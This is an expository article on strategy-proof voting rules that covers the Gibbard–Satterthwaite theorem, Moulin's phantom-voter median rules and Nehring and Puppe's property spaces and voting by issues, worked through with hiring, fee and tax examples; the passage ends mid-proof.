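# Strategy-proof voting on many issues: the Nehring–Puppe characterisations and connected preference domains

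## What strategy-proofness demands and what the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves open

In social choice theory, a voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get an outcome she likes better by misreporting her preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, with three or more alternatives and no limit on what voters might prefer, the only strategy-proof rules under which every alternative can win are dictatorships. Much of the later work therefore studies voting problems in which preferences have some structure. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe found a common description of the strategy-proof rules for a large class of such problems, including decisions on several questions at once. Related work assumes less structure, requiring only that the possible preferences form a connected whole.

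Strategy-proofness is attractive for practical reasons. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, point out that under such a rule a voter does best to vote sincerely, whether or not her beliefs about the other voters are correct. She needs no polls or tactical skill, and the rule's designer can trust that the decision depends on what voters actually want.

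### The basic terms

In a voting problem, a group must choose exactly one alternative from a finite set. Each alternative is a complete outcome, so if a council decides about a pool and a library together, "pool but no library" is one of four alternatives. Each voter has a preference ordering, which ranks all the alternatives from best to worst without ties, and her peak is the alternative at the top. The domain is the set of orderings that each voter might have. It is the same for every voter and may contain every possible ranking or only a few.

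A rule, or social choice function, assigns one alternative to every combination of orderings that the voters can report from the domain. The rule is onto if every alternative is the outcome for some combination of reports. It is strategy-proof if, for every voter, all orderings P and P′ in the domain, and all possible reports of the other voters, the outcome when she reports P is either the same as the outcome when she reports P′ or higher in P. Here P is her true ordering and P′ is the lie. Honesty must therefore be at least as good for her as lying whatever the others report, not just on average or against the reports she considers likely.

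A strategy-proof, onto rule must also respect a unanimous first choice. Suppose all voters have the peak x. Since the rule is onto, some combination of reports yields x. The voters then switch, one at a time, from those reports to their true orderings. If a switch moved the outcome away from x, that voter would do better by keeping her earlier report, which strategy-proofness rules out. So the outcome is still x when all voters report truthfully.

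A rule is dictatorial if one voter always gets her peak. It is anonymous if the outcome never changes when voters swap orderings, so all voters count alike. It is neutral if renaming the alternatives in every voter's ordering renames the outcome in the same way, so no alternative has a built-in advantage. A dictatorship is neutral but not anonymous, while a rule that requires a two-thirds majority to change the status quo is anonymous but not neutral.

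### How a voter gains by lying

Take plurality voting with three candidates, a, b and c, and three voters, where a wins if each candidate gets one vote. Bonanno, in *Misrepresentation of Preferences*, gives this case:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | b | c | a |
| Voter 2 | c | b | a |
| Voter 3 | a | b | c |

If all three vote honestly, each candidate gets one vote and a wins, which is the worst result for voter 1. If she votes for c instead, c wins by two votes to one, which she prefers.

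More refined rules have the same weakness. Under the Borda count, each voter gives the most points to her first choice, one point fewer to her second, and so on. In an example of Bonanno's with five voters and five candidates, c wins with 18 points if everyone reports honestly, while a and b get 17 each. Suppose one voter whose true ranking is a, c, d, b, e instead reports a, e, d, c, b. She already gives a the most points she can, but her false report takes two points from c and one from b, so a wins with 17 points to their 16 each.

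A rule is manipulable if even one voter has an opportunity of this kind in one situation. Bonanno also describes a variant of plurality in which voter 1's vote counts one and a half times. Voter 1 can never gain from lying under that rule, but it is still manipulable because the other two voters sometimes can.

### The theorem and its premise

Gibbard published the general result in 1973 and Satterthwaite, independently, in 1975. In Bonanno's formulation, if there are at least three alternatives and voters may report any strict ranking of them, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous first choices has a dictator. Barberà, in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, does not assume unanimity and states that any rule with more than two possible outcomes is either dictatorial or manipulable.

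The smallest case, with two voters and three alternatives, shows how drastic this is. Each voter can report any of six rankings, which gives 36 combinations of reports. A rule assigns one of the three alternatives to each combination, so there are about 150,000 trillion rules. Bonanno counts about 282 billion that respect unanimity. Exactly two of those are strategy-proof, the dictatorships of voter 1 and voter 2.

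The theorem has several conditions, and relaxing any of them might avoid its conclusion. It requires at least three alternatives. With only two, a voter can lie only by supporting the alternative she likes less, which never helps her under majority voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, also proved his result for systems without chance, and drawing a voter by lot and adopting her peak gives everybody a reason to be honest. But many decisions have more than two possible outcomes, and few groups would want to settle a budget by lottery. The condition that matters most in practice is that every preference ordering is admissible.

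One step of Bonanno's proof shows how this premise is used. Call the alternatives x, y and z, and write xyz for the ranking with x first and z last. Suppose voter 1 reports xyz and voter 2 reports yzx. The outcome cannot be z, because voter 1 could then put y on top and get y by unanimity. So it is x or y. If it is x, Bonanno shows, one pair of reports at a time, that voter 1 always gets her top alternative; if it is y, voter 2 always does. In the first case, the proof needs the ordering zxy to show that voter 1 gets z even when voter 2 ranks y first. A voter 1 with that ordering ranks y last, so if the outcome were y she would report xyz and get x.

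Now let x, y and z be a low, a middle and a high tax rate, and suppose that everyone whose favourite is an extreme rate ranks the middle rate second. Then zxy is not a possible preference, and the step fails. The conclusion that there must be a dictator fails too, because the rule that adopts the lower of the two voters' favourite rates fits the smaller table and has no dictator.

Shrinking the domain cannot make a strategy-proof rule manipulable, and it may make a manipulable rule strategy-proof. Strategy-proofness is a condition on every true ordering, every false report and every combination of the others' reports that the domain contains, and removing orderings removes some of these cases and adds none. *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* makes the same point in game-theoretic terms, noting that reports that were not dominant strategies (best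 whatever the others do) may become dominant. However, the guarantee covers only voters whose true preferences lie in the smaller domain, so somebody has to check that they do. A rule may also stop being onto when fewer reports are admissible.

### Moulin's result for a line

The tax example has single-peaked preferences, the oldest and best understood restriction. When the alternatives are arranged on a line, an ordering is single-peaked if, of any two alternatives on the same side of the voter's peak, the voter prefers the one nearer the peak. The voter may rank alternatives on opposite sides of the peak either way, so someone whose ideal fee is 40 euros may prefer 90 to 30 or 30 to 90.

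Duncan Black studied pairwise majority voting on this domain in the 1940s. Weymark (2011) recounts in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that Black showed that, with an odd number of voters, it selects the median of their peaks and nobody can manipulate it. On the full domain, voters can manipulate a rule Bonanno considers, which picks the candidate who beats each of the others in a pairwise vote, or a if there is none. When the true rankings are cab, bca and abc, the majority preferences form a cycle and a wins. The second voter, who ranks a last, can report cab and get c. No arrangement of a, b and c on a line makes all three rankings single-peaked, because each candidate is last in one of them and a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle candidate last. So neither this cycle nor this opportunity to manipulate can arise on the single-peaked domain.

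Restricting voters to single-peaked preferences does not make every voting rule strategy-proof. Plurality voting can still be manipulated. The three rankings in the plurality example above are all single-peaked with b in the middle, and voter 1 still gains by not voting for b.

Suppose five members of a club choose an annual fee between 0 and 100 euros, and their peaks are 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90. If the fee is the average of their reports, honest reports give 44, but the member with peak 90 can raise the fee to 46 by reporting 100. She can't do this under the median rule, which gives 30 whether she reports 90 or 100. She can change the median only by reporting less than 30, which moves it further from her peak. Similarly, the members at 10 and 20 can only raise the median, and the member at 30 already gets their preferred fee.

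In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed how far one can go beyond the plain median. Add to the real votes some fixed votes, which later authors called phantom voters, and take the median of the whole lot. For five voters and four phantoms, that means the fifth of nine numbers:

| Positions of the four phantoms | All nine votes in order | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 10, 20, **30**, 70, 90, 100, 100 | 30 |
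| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 10, **20**, 30, 70, 90, 100 | 20 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 10, 20, 20, 30, **40**, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 40 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 10, 20, 30, 50, **50**, 50, 50, 70, 90 | 50 |

With two phantoms at 0 and two at 100, the outcome is the median of the members' peaks. Moving one phantom from 100 to 0 shifts the outcome to the second-lowest peak, so the fee reaches a given level only if at least four of the five members want at least that much. Putting all four phantoms at 50 makes 50 a status quo that the club leaves only if all five members want to move in the same direction. No member has a reason to lie under any of these rules, because the phantoms' positions don't depend on what the members report.

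Moulin's theorem is that there are no other anonymous rules of this kind. In Weymark's version, consider rules for n voters with single-peaked preferences on a line whose outcome depends on nothing but the peaks x₁, …, xₙ. Such a rule is anonymous and strategy-proof if and only if there are n + 1 fixed points b₀, …, bₙ for which the outcome is always

med(x₁, …, xₙ, b₀, …, bₙ).

If the rule must also be efficient, meaning that it never picks an alternative when all voters prefer some other one, then n − 1 phantoms suffice. Two of the n + 1 phantoms then sit at opposite ends of the line and cancel out, which is why four were enough for the club. If all n + 1 phantoms sit at a single point, the rule is strategy-proof but useless, because it picks that point however people vote.

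A strategy-proof rule must ignore how far a voter's peak is from the outcome. Suppose the outcome lies above a voter's peak and she could lower it by changing her report, perhaps to a point far below her peak. Some single-peaked ordering with the same peak ranks the new outcome above the old, and a voter with that ordering would lie. As Jennings and colleagues set out, a strategy-proof rule therefore lets a voter who changes her report move the outcome only further from her peak, on the same side. Replacing every vote below the outcome with the lowest possible vote, and every vote above it with the highest, therefore leaves the outcome unchanged.

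This also gives the phantoms a concrete meaning, which helps in choosing them. With the four phantoms in ascending order, the first is the fee that results if one member reports 100 and the other four report 0; the second is the fee if two report 100, and so on. If a club thinks the fee should be 40 when two of its five members report 100 and the rest report 0, its second phantom is 40. The evenly spaced phantoms in the third row of the table follow the same proportion for every number of members, and Jennings and colleagues show that no other strategy-proof rule is proportional in this sense.

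Moulin also covered rules that do not treat voters alike. Each group S of voters, including the empty one, has a fixed point a(S), and a larger group never has a higher point than a smaller group it contains. Each group's number is the larger of a(S) and the highest peak in the group, and the outcome is the smallest of these numbers. The group can enforce a(S) as a ceiling, because if all its members have peaks at or below a(S), the outcome cannot exceed it. Barberà describes a rule of this type for two voters. With illustrative numbers for the fee, voter 1 gets her peak if it lies between 30 and 70. Otherwise the outcome is the median of the two peaks and whichever of 30 and 70 is nearer to hers. Weymark derived the phantom theorem from this more general one. If the rule is anonymous, a(S) can depend only on the size of the group, so the n + 1 possible sizes, from 0 to n, give at most n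 + 1 different points.

Weymark proved that a strategy-proof rule on this domain depends only on members' peaks if and only if its possible outcomes have no gaps. An onto rule has no gaps, so assuming that only peaks matter adds no restriction for onto rules. With gaps, a strategy-proof rule needs more information than the peaks. For example, a majority vote between only two fees, 0 and 100, is strategy-proof, but a peak of 50 does not reveal which of the two a member prefers.

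### From one line to many issues

Moulin's theorem covers one question whose answers lie on a line. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, studied groups that choose a set of objects, such as a club admitting new members, and found that strategy-proof rules decide on each object by a separate vote. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, covered both cases by allowing several questions, each with its own line of answers. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1997) then allowed for constraints that rule out some combinations of answers. Nehring and Puppe's project began when one of them heard Barberà survey the field at a conference in Alicante in 2000. Their long 2002 manuscript dropped the assumption that answers lie on given lines and started from an arbitrary set of alternatives. They developed it into *The Structure of Strategy-Proof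 Social Choice*, which contains the general characterisation, and companion papers on which domains allow rules that are non-dictatorial, anonymous or efficient.

For somebody with an actual decision to organise, these results fit together into a procedure:

1. Describe the alternatives. List the outcomes that are really possible, and the properties that some of them have and others lack, such as "the fee is at most 40".
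2. Check the preferences. Find out whether the orderings that voters might plausibly have fit that description, as preferences over fees fit a line.
3. Find the admissible rules. On a line this means placing phantoms; in general it means fixing which groups of voters can carry which property, so that the winning properties never contradict each other.
4. Test the rules that remain for dictatorship, and see how equally they can treat voters and alternatives.
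5. If there are several issues, establish whether the group can decide them independently or whether constraints tie them together, and apply the results accordingly.
6. Judge the outcome. With several issues, a rule that nobody can manipulate may still choose something that every voter likes less than another available alternative.

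## Describing the alternatives by their properties and checking that preferences fit

Nehring and Puppe extend single-peakedness to alternatives that do not lie on a line. They list properties that some alternatives have and others lack, and use shared properties to define which alternatives lie between others.

In one of their examples, a committee must hire at least one of three applicants, A, B and C. The outcome ab means that it hires A and B but not C. The seven possible outcomes are a, b, c, ab, ac, bc and abc. Three unrestricted yes-or-no decisions would give eight outcomes, one for each corner of a cube, but this committee cannot reject everybody.

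### Property spaces

Formally, a property is just the set of alternatives that have it. "A in" is the set {a, ab, ac, abc}. The committee's list has six properties:

| Property | Outcomes with it | Negation | Outcomes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in | a, ab, ac, abc | A out | b, c, bc |
| B in | b, ab, bc, abc | B out | a, c, ac |
| C in | c, ac, bc, abc | C out | a, b, ab |

A property space is a finite set X of alternatives together with a list ℋ of properties that meets three conditions:

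- **H1.** At least one alternative has each listed property: if H ∈ ℋ, then H ≠ ∅.
- **H2.** The list contains the negation of every property on it: if H ∈ ℋ, then Hᶜ ∈ ℋ, where Hᶜ is the set of alternatives without H.
- **H3.** The list tells any two alternatives apart: if x ≠ y, some H ∈ ℋ contains x but not y.

H1 and H2 together exclude any property that all alternatives have, because no alternative would have its negation. "At least one applicant in" therefore cannot be on the committee's list. By H2 the properties come in pairs, and each pair is an issue, a yes-or-no question. H3 would fail if the list covered only A and B, because ab and abc would then have the same properties.

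Under H3, no two alternatives have the same combination of properties. Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, use this to write each alternative as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per issue. Any property space with K issues is therefore a set of corners of a K-dimensional cube, and voting problems with the same number of issues differ only in which corners are missing.

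Different lists of properties can describe the same alternatives, and the choice of list affects which voting rules are possible. Nehring and Puppe give the example of a group that must agree on a ranking in which ties may occur. If the properties are pairwise comparisons such as "x is at least as good as y", only dictatorships meet their conditions on a voting rule. If the properties instead record which sets of items form the bottom part of the ranking, an odd number of voters can decide every property by majority vote without contradiction. They liken asking what is possible before fixing a list to asking whether a function is continuous before fixing a topology.

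### Betweenness and single-peaked preferences

An alternative y is between x and z if y has every listed property that x and z share:

for all H ∈ ℋ, if x ∈ H and z ∈ H, then y ∈ H.

In the hiring problem, a and b share only the property "C out". Since ab also has that property, it lies between a and b. The outcomes a and bc share no properties, so all seven outcomes lie between them. Two alternatives are neighbours if no third alternative lies between them, as with a and ab.

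An ordering with peak p is generalised single-peaked if it ranks y above z whenever y is between p and z and y ≠ z. Nehring and Puppe also give an equivalent test, which is easier to apply to real voters. An ordering passes if one can sort the listed properties into good and bad ones so that

1. a property is good exactly when its negation is bad;
2. y ranks above z whenever y ≠ z and y has all of z's good properties;
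3. some alternative has all the good properties.

That alternative is the peak. To see that the two definitions agree, we call the peak's properties good and all others bad. Then z's good properties are the ones it shares with the peak, so y is between the peak and z exactly when y has all of them.

The test asks, in effect, whether a voter's opinion of a property stays the same whatever else comes with it, and whether she can have everything she wants at once. Take a committee member who likes A and B and does not want C. Suppose "A in" is worth 4 points to her, "C out" 3 and "B in" 2:

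| Outcome | Good properties | Points |
|---|---|---|
| ab | A in, B in, C out | 9 |
| a | A in, C out | 7 |
| abc | A in, B in | 6 |
| b | B in, C out | 5 |
| ac | A in | 4 |
| bc | B in | 2 |
| c | none | 0 |

Her ordering, ab ≻ a ≻ abc ≻ b ≻ ac ≻ bc ≻ c, is admissible, as is any other ordering without ties that comes from giving positive points to a compatible set of good properties. Single-peakedness also allows orderings that no allocation of points can produce. For example, another member with peak ab may prefer a to b but prefer bc to ac.

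Suppose a member would rather hire nobody. Since that is impossible, she wants to hire as few people as possible, and her ordering is a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ ab ≻ ac ≻ bc ≻ abc. This ordering is inadmissible because ab lies between her peak a and the outcome b, but she ranks ab below b. No available outcome has all three of her good properties, "A out", "B out" and "C out".

Of the 5,040 strict orderings of the seven outcomes, only 144 are generalised single-peaked. The peak is abc in 48 of these and each of the other six outcomes in 16.

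If the committee expects members who want few hires, it can add the issues "only one applicant in" and "all three in", with their negations, to its list. The outcomes a and b then share "only one applicant in", which ab lacks, so ab is no longer between them, and the ordering that failed before now passes. A longer list can only remove cases of betweenness, so it admits at least as many orderings. But fewer rules may be strategy-proof on the larger domain, so the list should be only as long as needed to cover the preferences that members may really have.

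### From the line to the unrestricted domain

For a fee set in steps of ten euros, each gap between neighbouring fees is an issue with two properties, such as "at most 40" and "at least 50". The fees 20 and 60 share the properties "at least 20" and "at most 60", so the fees between them are those from 20 to 60, and generalised single-peaked preferences are the ordinary single-peaked ones. Nehring and Puppe, in *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules*, do the same for a tree, which is a network without loops. Each link divides the tree's points into two sets, one on each side of the link, and these sets are the properties. A town could describe possible sites for a clinic this way if its roads never form a circuit.

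When a group decides several yes-or-no questions and every combination of answers is possible, the alternatives are all the corners of a cube. An alternative y is between x and z if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. The generalised single-peaked orderings are then exactly the separable ones, in which the better answer to one question does not depend on the answers to the others. In symbols, for all x and y and every question k,

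x ≻ (x₋ₖ, yₖ) if and only if (y₋ₖ, xₖ) ≻ y,

where (x₋ₖ, yₖ) is x with its answer to question k replaced by y's.

A resident who wants both a pool and a library may rank "pool only" and "library only" in either order, but she must rank "neither" last. If she would rather have neither than only one of them, her preference is not separable. A preference that depends on a total is not separable either. Nehring and Puppe imagine member states of a union deciding which policy areas they will settle by majority vote in future. A state that cares how many areas this covers treats majority voting in one area as a substitute for majority voting in another, so its preferences do not fit.

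When questions have more than two answers, y is likewise between x and z if it is between them on every component. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, applies this to groups that choose an interval, such as the start and end of a meeting. If a member's ideal meeting runs from 10:00 to 17:00, a meeting from 12:00 to 18:00 lies between her ideal and one from 14:00 to 20:00, so she prefers the meeting that starts at 12:00 to the one that starts at 14:00. As in the hiring problem, some combinations are missing, here because a meeting cannot end before it starts.

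At the other extreme, the only listed properties are "is x" and "is not x" for each alternative x. Any two alternatives x and z share the property "is not y" for any third alternative y. Since y lacks that property, it is not between them. With three or more alternatives, nothing is ever between two others, so every strict ordering is single-peaked and belongs to the domain. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is therefore about this particular property space. Because this space fits any strict preferences, finding a space that fits the voters' preferences is always possible, and it helps only if many alternatives in that space lie between others.

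Suppose, finally, that a town will put a shelter at one of six stops on a circular bus route, x₁ to x₆, and that people prefer one stop to another if it lies on a shortest route from the other to their favourite. The properties are the half-circles, or sets of three consecutive stops. Each half-circle and its complement form an issue, such as {x₁, x₂, x₃} and {x₄, x₅, x₆}, so there are three issues. The stop x₂ is between x₁ and x₃, and every stop is between two opposite ones such as x₁ and x₄. A voter with peak x₁ must therefore rank x₂ above x₃, x₆ above x₅, and x₄ last. She may interleave the two sides in any way, which gives six orderings for each peak. Her worst stop, x₄, lies between x₃ and x₅, whereas on a line an alternative between two others cannot be worse than both.

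A different hiring problem has the same structure. If the committee must hire one or two of the three applicants, there are six possible outcomes. When these are arranged in a circle in the order a, ab, b, bc, c, ac, each of "A in", "B in" and "C in" covers three consecutive places. Nehring and Puppe (2005), in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II*, draw this six-point cycle as a cube without two opposite corners.

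### How many orderings a domain needs

Nehring and Puppe's characterisation does not require that voters might have every generalised single-peaked ordering. A smaller domain D is enough if it is rich, which means that it satisfies two conditions:

- **R1.** For any neighbours x and y, some ordering in D has x first and y second: x ≻ y ≻ w for every other alternative w.
- **R2.** If y is not between x and z, some ordering in D has the peak x and ranks z above y.

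R2 ensures that the domain contains enough preference orderings to constrain strategy-proof rules. Suppose a rule depends only on voters' peaks, and a voter with peak x gets y if she is honest and z if she lies. If y is between x and z, she prefers y and has no reason to lie. If y is not between them, R2 guarantees that the domain contains an ordering with peak x that ranks z above y, and a voter with that ordering would lie. A strategy-proof rule must therefore give an honest voter something between her peak and whatever she could obtain by lying.

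R1 helps to show that an onto, strategy-proof rule depends only on voters' peaks. With two voters, each report by voter 1 leaves voter 2 a menu of attainable outcomes, and strategy-proofness requires that voter 2 gets the outcome on the menu that her reported ordering ranks highest. If that ordering ranks x first and its neighbour y second, and the outcome is y, then the menu contains y but not x. Nehring and Puppe use such orderings to show, step by step, that any two reports by voter 1 with the same peak leave the same menu. Yu's richness condition has the same form as R2. Yu's main result needs no counterpart to R1 because it assumes that the rule depends only on peaks.

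In the hiring problem, 18 of the 144 single-peaked orderings can form a rich domain. R1 needs one ordering for each neighbour of each peak. The outcomes a, b and c have two neighbours each and the other four outcomes have three, which makes 18. It is possible to choose these orderings so that R2 holds as well. For the peak a, these two will do:

- a ≻ ab ≻ b ≻ ac ≻ abc ≻ c ≻ bc
- a ≻ ac ≻ c ≻ ab ≻ abc ≻ b ≻ bc

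Wherever single-peakedness leaves open which of two outcomes is better for a voter with peak a, these two orderings disagree.

Nehring and Puppe show that all rich domains on the same property space have the same onto, strategy-proof rules, however many orderings they contain, so only the betweenness matters. A committee that can narrow its members' preferences from the 144 orderings to those 18 therefore gains no additional rule. It also gains none by establishing that its members rank the alternatives using points, since the orderings that points can produce also form a rich domain.

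The same holds where there is no betweenness. If, for every pair of alternatives x and y, some voter might rank x first and y second, then no alternative lies between two others, and the domain is rich. With ten alternatives, 90 well-chosen orderings out of more than 3.6 million are enough to meet this condition, and they leave only dictatorships, just as the unrestricted domain does.

### Starting from a list of orderings

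Sometimes a group has a good idea of which orderings are plausible but no list of properties. Theorem 1 in Nehring and Puppe tells it whether a suitable list exists. First, compute the betweenness from the orderings themselves: y is between x and z if every ordering in D with peak x ranks y above z. (By convention, z also counts as being between x and z.) Then check that every alternative is the peak of some ordering, and apply four tests:

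| Test | Requirement | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If y is between x and z, it is also between z and x. | Everyone whose favourite tax rate is the low one prefers the middle rate to the high one, but everyone whose favourite is the high rate prefers the low one to the middle one. |
| Transitivity | If x′ and z′ are between x and z, and y is between x′ and z′, then y is between x and z. | Three villages each have a direct road to the same two market towns, there are no other roads, and people prefer places on a shortest route to their favourite. |
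| Separation | If y is not between x and z, some division of the alternatives into two parts puts x and z in one part and y in the other, and each part contains everything between its own members. | The villages and market towns again. |
| Closure | If, for every other alternative w, some ordering with peak x ranks y above w, then some ordering with peak x ranks y second. | The only orderings with peak x are x ≻ v ≻ y ≻ w and x ≻ w ≻ y ≻ v. |

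In the road example, both market towns lie between any two villages, and the third village lies between the market towns. But no shortest route from the first village to the second passes through the third, so transitivity fails. Separation fails too, because any part that contains two villages and everything between its members must also contain the third village.

The domain is rich and single-peaked on some property space if and only if it passes all these checks. R2 then holds automatically, because if y is not between x and z, some ordering with peak x must rank z above y. Closure provides the orderings that R1 needs. The properties can be all the parts that qualify under the separation test, though a shorter list often works. Nehring and Puppe point out that several lists may fit one domain but all produce the same betweenness, so the group may use whichever is most convenient.

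In the earlier example of three tax rates, voters who favour an extreme rate rank the middle rate second, and voters who favour the middle rate may rank the extremes either way. The middle rate therefore lies between the extremes, whichever extreme we start from, and neither extreme lies between the other two rates. From these four orderings, the separation test recovers the properties of the line, which separate low from the other two rates and high from the other two.

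A domain that fails the tests does not fit any property space in the required way, so Nehring and Puppe's characterisation does not cover it. Such a domain may still have good strategy-proof rules, and research on other notions of connectedness deals with some of these cases.

Nehring and Puppe also apply the procedure to a domain whose structure is much less obvious, which they call "doing the opposite". To make it concrete, suppose that a council will take exactly one of six measures: raise or cut the property tax, build or sell flats, extend or shorten library hours. Whenever a member prefers one measure to another, she also prefers the opposite of the second to the opposite of the first. A possible ordering is

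raise ≻ build ≻ extend ≻ shorten ≻ sell ≻ cut.

The bottom half mirrors the top half, so there are 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 such orderings. Everyone who most wants to raise the tax ranks cutting it last, so all the measures lie between raising and cutting. Any measure other than cutting can come second for such a member, so no measure lies between two others unless those two are opposites. These orderings pass all the tests. Single-peakedness requires only that the opposite of the peak comes last, which is true of 144 orderings. The 48 mirrored orderings form a rich domain within those 144, and the mirroring among the other measures does not affect which rules are strategy-proof.

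The properties in this case are the sets that contain one measure from each opposite pair, such as {raise, build, extend} and its complement {cut, sell, shorten}. Most of these eight sets have no natural meaning, so a property in the formal sense need not be a question that anybody would put on a ballot.

### What the framework assumes about voters

The orderings have no ties, so the domain contains no ordering for a committee member who cares only whether A gets a job and is otherwise indifferent. Nehring and Puppe exclude ties to keep the exposition simple and treat the more general case in their 2002 manuscript.

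Because all voters must share one domain, it is not enough for each voter's preferences to be single-peaked in some way. Suppose some voters arrange three options on a line as low, middle, high, while others arrange them as middle, low, high. Each group has four single-peaked orderings. Together they have all six possible orderings, so the common domain is unrestricted and only dictatorships remain.

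Finally, each voter's ideal must be among the available alternatives. In some problems the constraint ensures this. Nehring and Puppe consider a group that divides a fixed budget among several public goods. Everyone wants more of every good, so without the budget nobody would have an ideal point. One division is between two others if it gives every good an amount between the amounts they give it. If a member's benefits from the different goods add up, and each further unit of a good adds less than the one before, then her best affordable division is her peak. In the hiring problem, by contrast, the assumption excludes any member who wants to hire nobody, and Nehring and Puppe call it "clearly restrictive" there. Such infeasible peaks can arise wherever a constraint forbids something that voters want.

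## Why every strategy-proof rule is a separate vote on each property

Once a group has a property space that fits its voters' preferences, it can decide each property by a vote. Suppose the hiring committee, which must hire at least one of A, B and C, has three members with the peaks ab, bc and c. One vote is enough to hire A, while B and C need two votes each:

| Applicant | Members who want the applicant | Votes needed | Result |
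|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | in |
| B | 1 and 2 | 2 | in |
| C | 2 and 3 | 2 | in |

The outcome is abc, although it is nobody's peak. Nehring and Puppe call this procedure voting by issues. They proved that on a rich domain every onto, strategy-proof rule works this way, even if it is usually described differently.

### Winning coalitions

To define such a rule, we choose a family 𝒲(H) of winning coalitions for each property H. A voter supports H if her peak has it, and a coalition wins for H if its members' support is enough to ensure that the outcome has H. Each family contains at least one coalition but never the empty one, and every coalition that includes a winning coalition also wins. In the example, every non-empty coalition wins for "A in". Only the full committee wins for "A out", because a single vote for A defeats it.

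The coalitions for a property and its negation must fit together. For every group W,

W ∈ 𝒲(H) if and only if Wᶜ ∉ 𝒲(Hᶜ),

where Wᶜ contains all the voters outside W. If exactly the members of W support H, everyone else supports Hᶜ, so the condition ensures that one of the two properties wins and the other loses. A strict majority requirement for both sides violates it when there are four voters, because a two-to-two split carries neither. The group then has to favour one side, for instance by letting two votes carry H and requiring three for Hᶜ.

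The rule selects the alternative x whose properties all win:

x is the outcome if and only if, for every H with x ∈ H, the voters whose peaks are in H form a coalition in 𝒲(H).

At most one alternative can pass this test, since any two differ in some property and only one side of that issue wins. But it may be that none passes. Nehring and Puppe call the coalitions consistent if, for every combination of peaks, some alternative passes. The committee's coalitions are consistent. To reject everybody, A would need to have no votes and B and C at most one each. Then at least one of the three members would support no applicant, which no available peak allows.

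In Theorem 2 of their 2007 paper in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, Nehring and Puppe show that a rule on a rich domain is strategy-proof and onto if and only if it is voting by issues with consistent winning coalitions. Barberà, Massó and Neme had proved a counterpart for domains that contain all the single-peaked orderings. Extending their result to smaller rich domains takes extra steps in the proof.

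### Only the peaks can matter

Voting by issues uses only each voter's peak, so the proof must show that the outcome of any onto, strategy-proof rule does not depend on the rest of a voter's ordering.

Suppose there are two voters, and let P and P′ be two orderings of voter 1 with the same peak x. Each ordering determines a menu of outcomes that voter 2 can attain, and she gets the one she ranks highest. So if P and P′ give her the same menu, they lead to the same outcome. Both menus contain x, because voter 2 can also report x as her peak, which makes x the unanimous choice.

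Under condition R1, whenever two alternatives are neighbours, some admissible ordering ranks one first and the other second. Suppose y is on the menu that P leaves, and y′ is a neighbour of y that lies between y and x. Then y′ is also on the menu. If it weren't, voter 2 could report an ordering with y′ first and y second, and get y. Voter 1 could then report the same ordering, making y′ the unanimous first choice. Voter 1 prefers y′ to y because y′ lies between her peak x and y, so she would gain by lying, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

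Now suppose that y is on the menu for P but not on the menu for P′. Again choose a neighbour y′ of y between y and x, which must be on the menu for P. If y′ were also on the menu for P′, voter 2 could report an ordering with y first and y′ second. The outcome would then be y if voter 1 reports P, and y′ if voter 1 reports P′. A voter 1 whose true ordering is P prefers y′, so she would gain by reporting P′, which strategy-proofness rules out. Hence y′ is not on the menu for P′ either. Repeating this step eventually shows that x is not on the menu for P′. But x is on both menus, so the menus must be the same.

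For more voters, Nehring and Puppe use induction. They fix voter 1's report and consider the menu of outcomes that the other voters can reach together. The others can reach any outcome on this menu by all reporting the same ordering, so the two-voter argument shows that the menu depends only on voter 1's peak. The menu may not contain every alternative, but it is "gated", meaning that for any peak it contains an item between that peak and everything else on the menu. That item serves as a remaining voter's peak in the smaller problem, which has one voter fewer and is again single-peaked. A final comparison shows that P and P′ also lead to the same rule among the remaining voters.

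Other authors had proved similar results separately for particular models. *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property* (Weymark 2008) proposed a general proof strategy for domains that are the same for every voter.

### Added support never removes a property

Member 1 of the committee has the peak ab, and the outcome abc includes C, whom she does not want. C has two votes without her, so she can't prevent the appointment. A different report could only change the outcome to ac, bc or c. She likes each of these less than abc, because abc lies between it and her peak. She might be willing to give up A to have C rejected, but if she withdrew her vote for A, she would lose A and C would still be appointed.

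Monotonicity in properties, as Nehring and Puppe call it, makes lying useless here. Suppose the outcome has H, and the voters then change their peaks so that everyone who supported H still does. Under a monotone rule, the new outcome also has H, however support for other properties changes.

A peaks-only rule with this feature is strategy-proof. Suppose a voter's peak is p, and the outcome is y if she reports it truthfully and z if she tells some lie. Take any property H that p and z share. When she switches from the lie to the truth, she supports H and nobody else changes their report, so H keeps all its support. Since z has H, y must have it too. So y has every property that p and z share, which means it lies between them. If her preferences are single-peaked, she therefore prefers y to z, unless they are the same outcome.

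Without monotonicity, a member can gain by lying. Suppose the committee hires every applicant with at least two votes, or only A if there is none, but drops A whenever all three applicants have exactly two votes. With the peaks abc, ab and c, the outcome is bc. If member 1 reports ac instead of her true peak abc, B loses a vote and the outcome is ac. A has two votes either way, but is rejected if member 1 honestly votes for B, so she will lie if she prefers ac to bc.

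Condition R2 guarantees that the domain contains a preference like hers. As explained earlier, R2 forces a strategy-proof, peaks-only rule to give an honest voter something between her peak and whatever a lie would bring. Now suppose that a peaks-only rule is not monotone. Changing the peaks one voter at a time, we find a voter whose switch from peak q to peak p moves the outcome from y, which has some property H, to z, which lacks it, even though she has not withdrawn support from H. There are two cases:

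- If p has H, then p and y share H and z lacks it. A voter with peak p gets z if she is honest and y if she reports q, but z is not between p and y.
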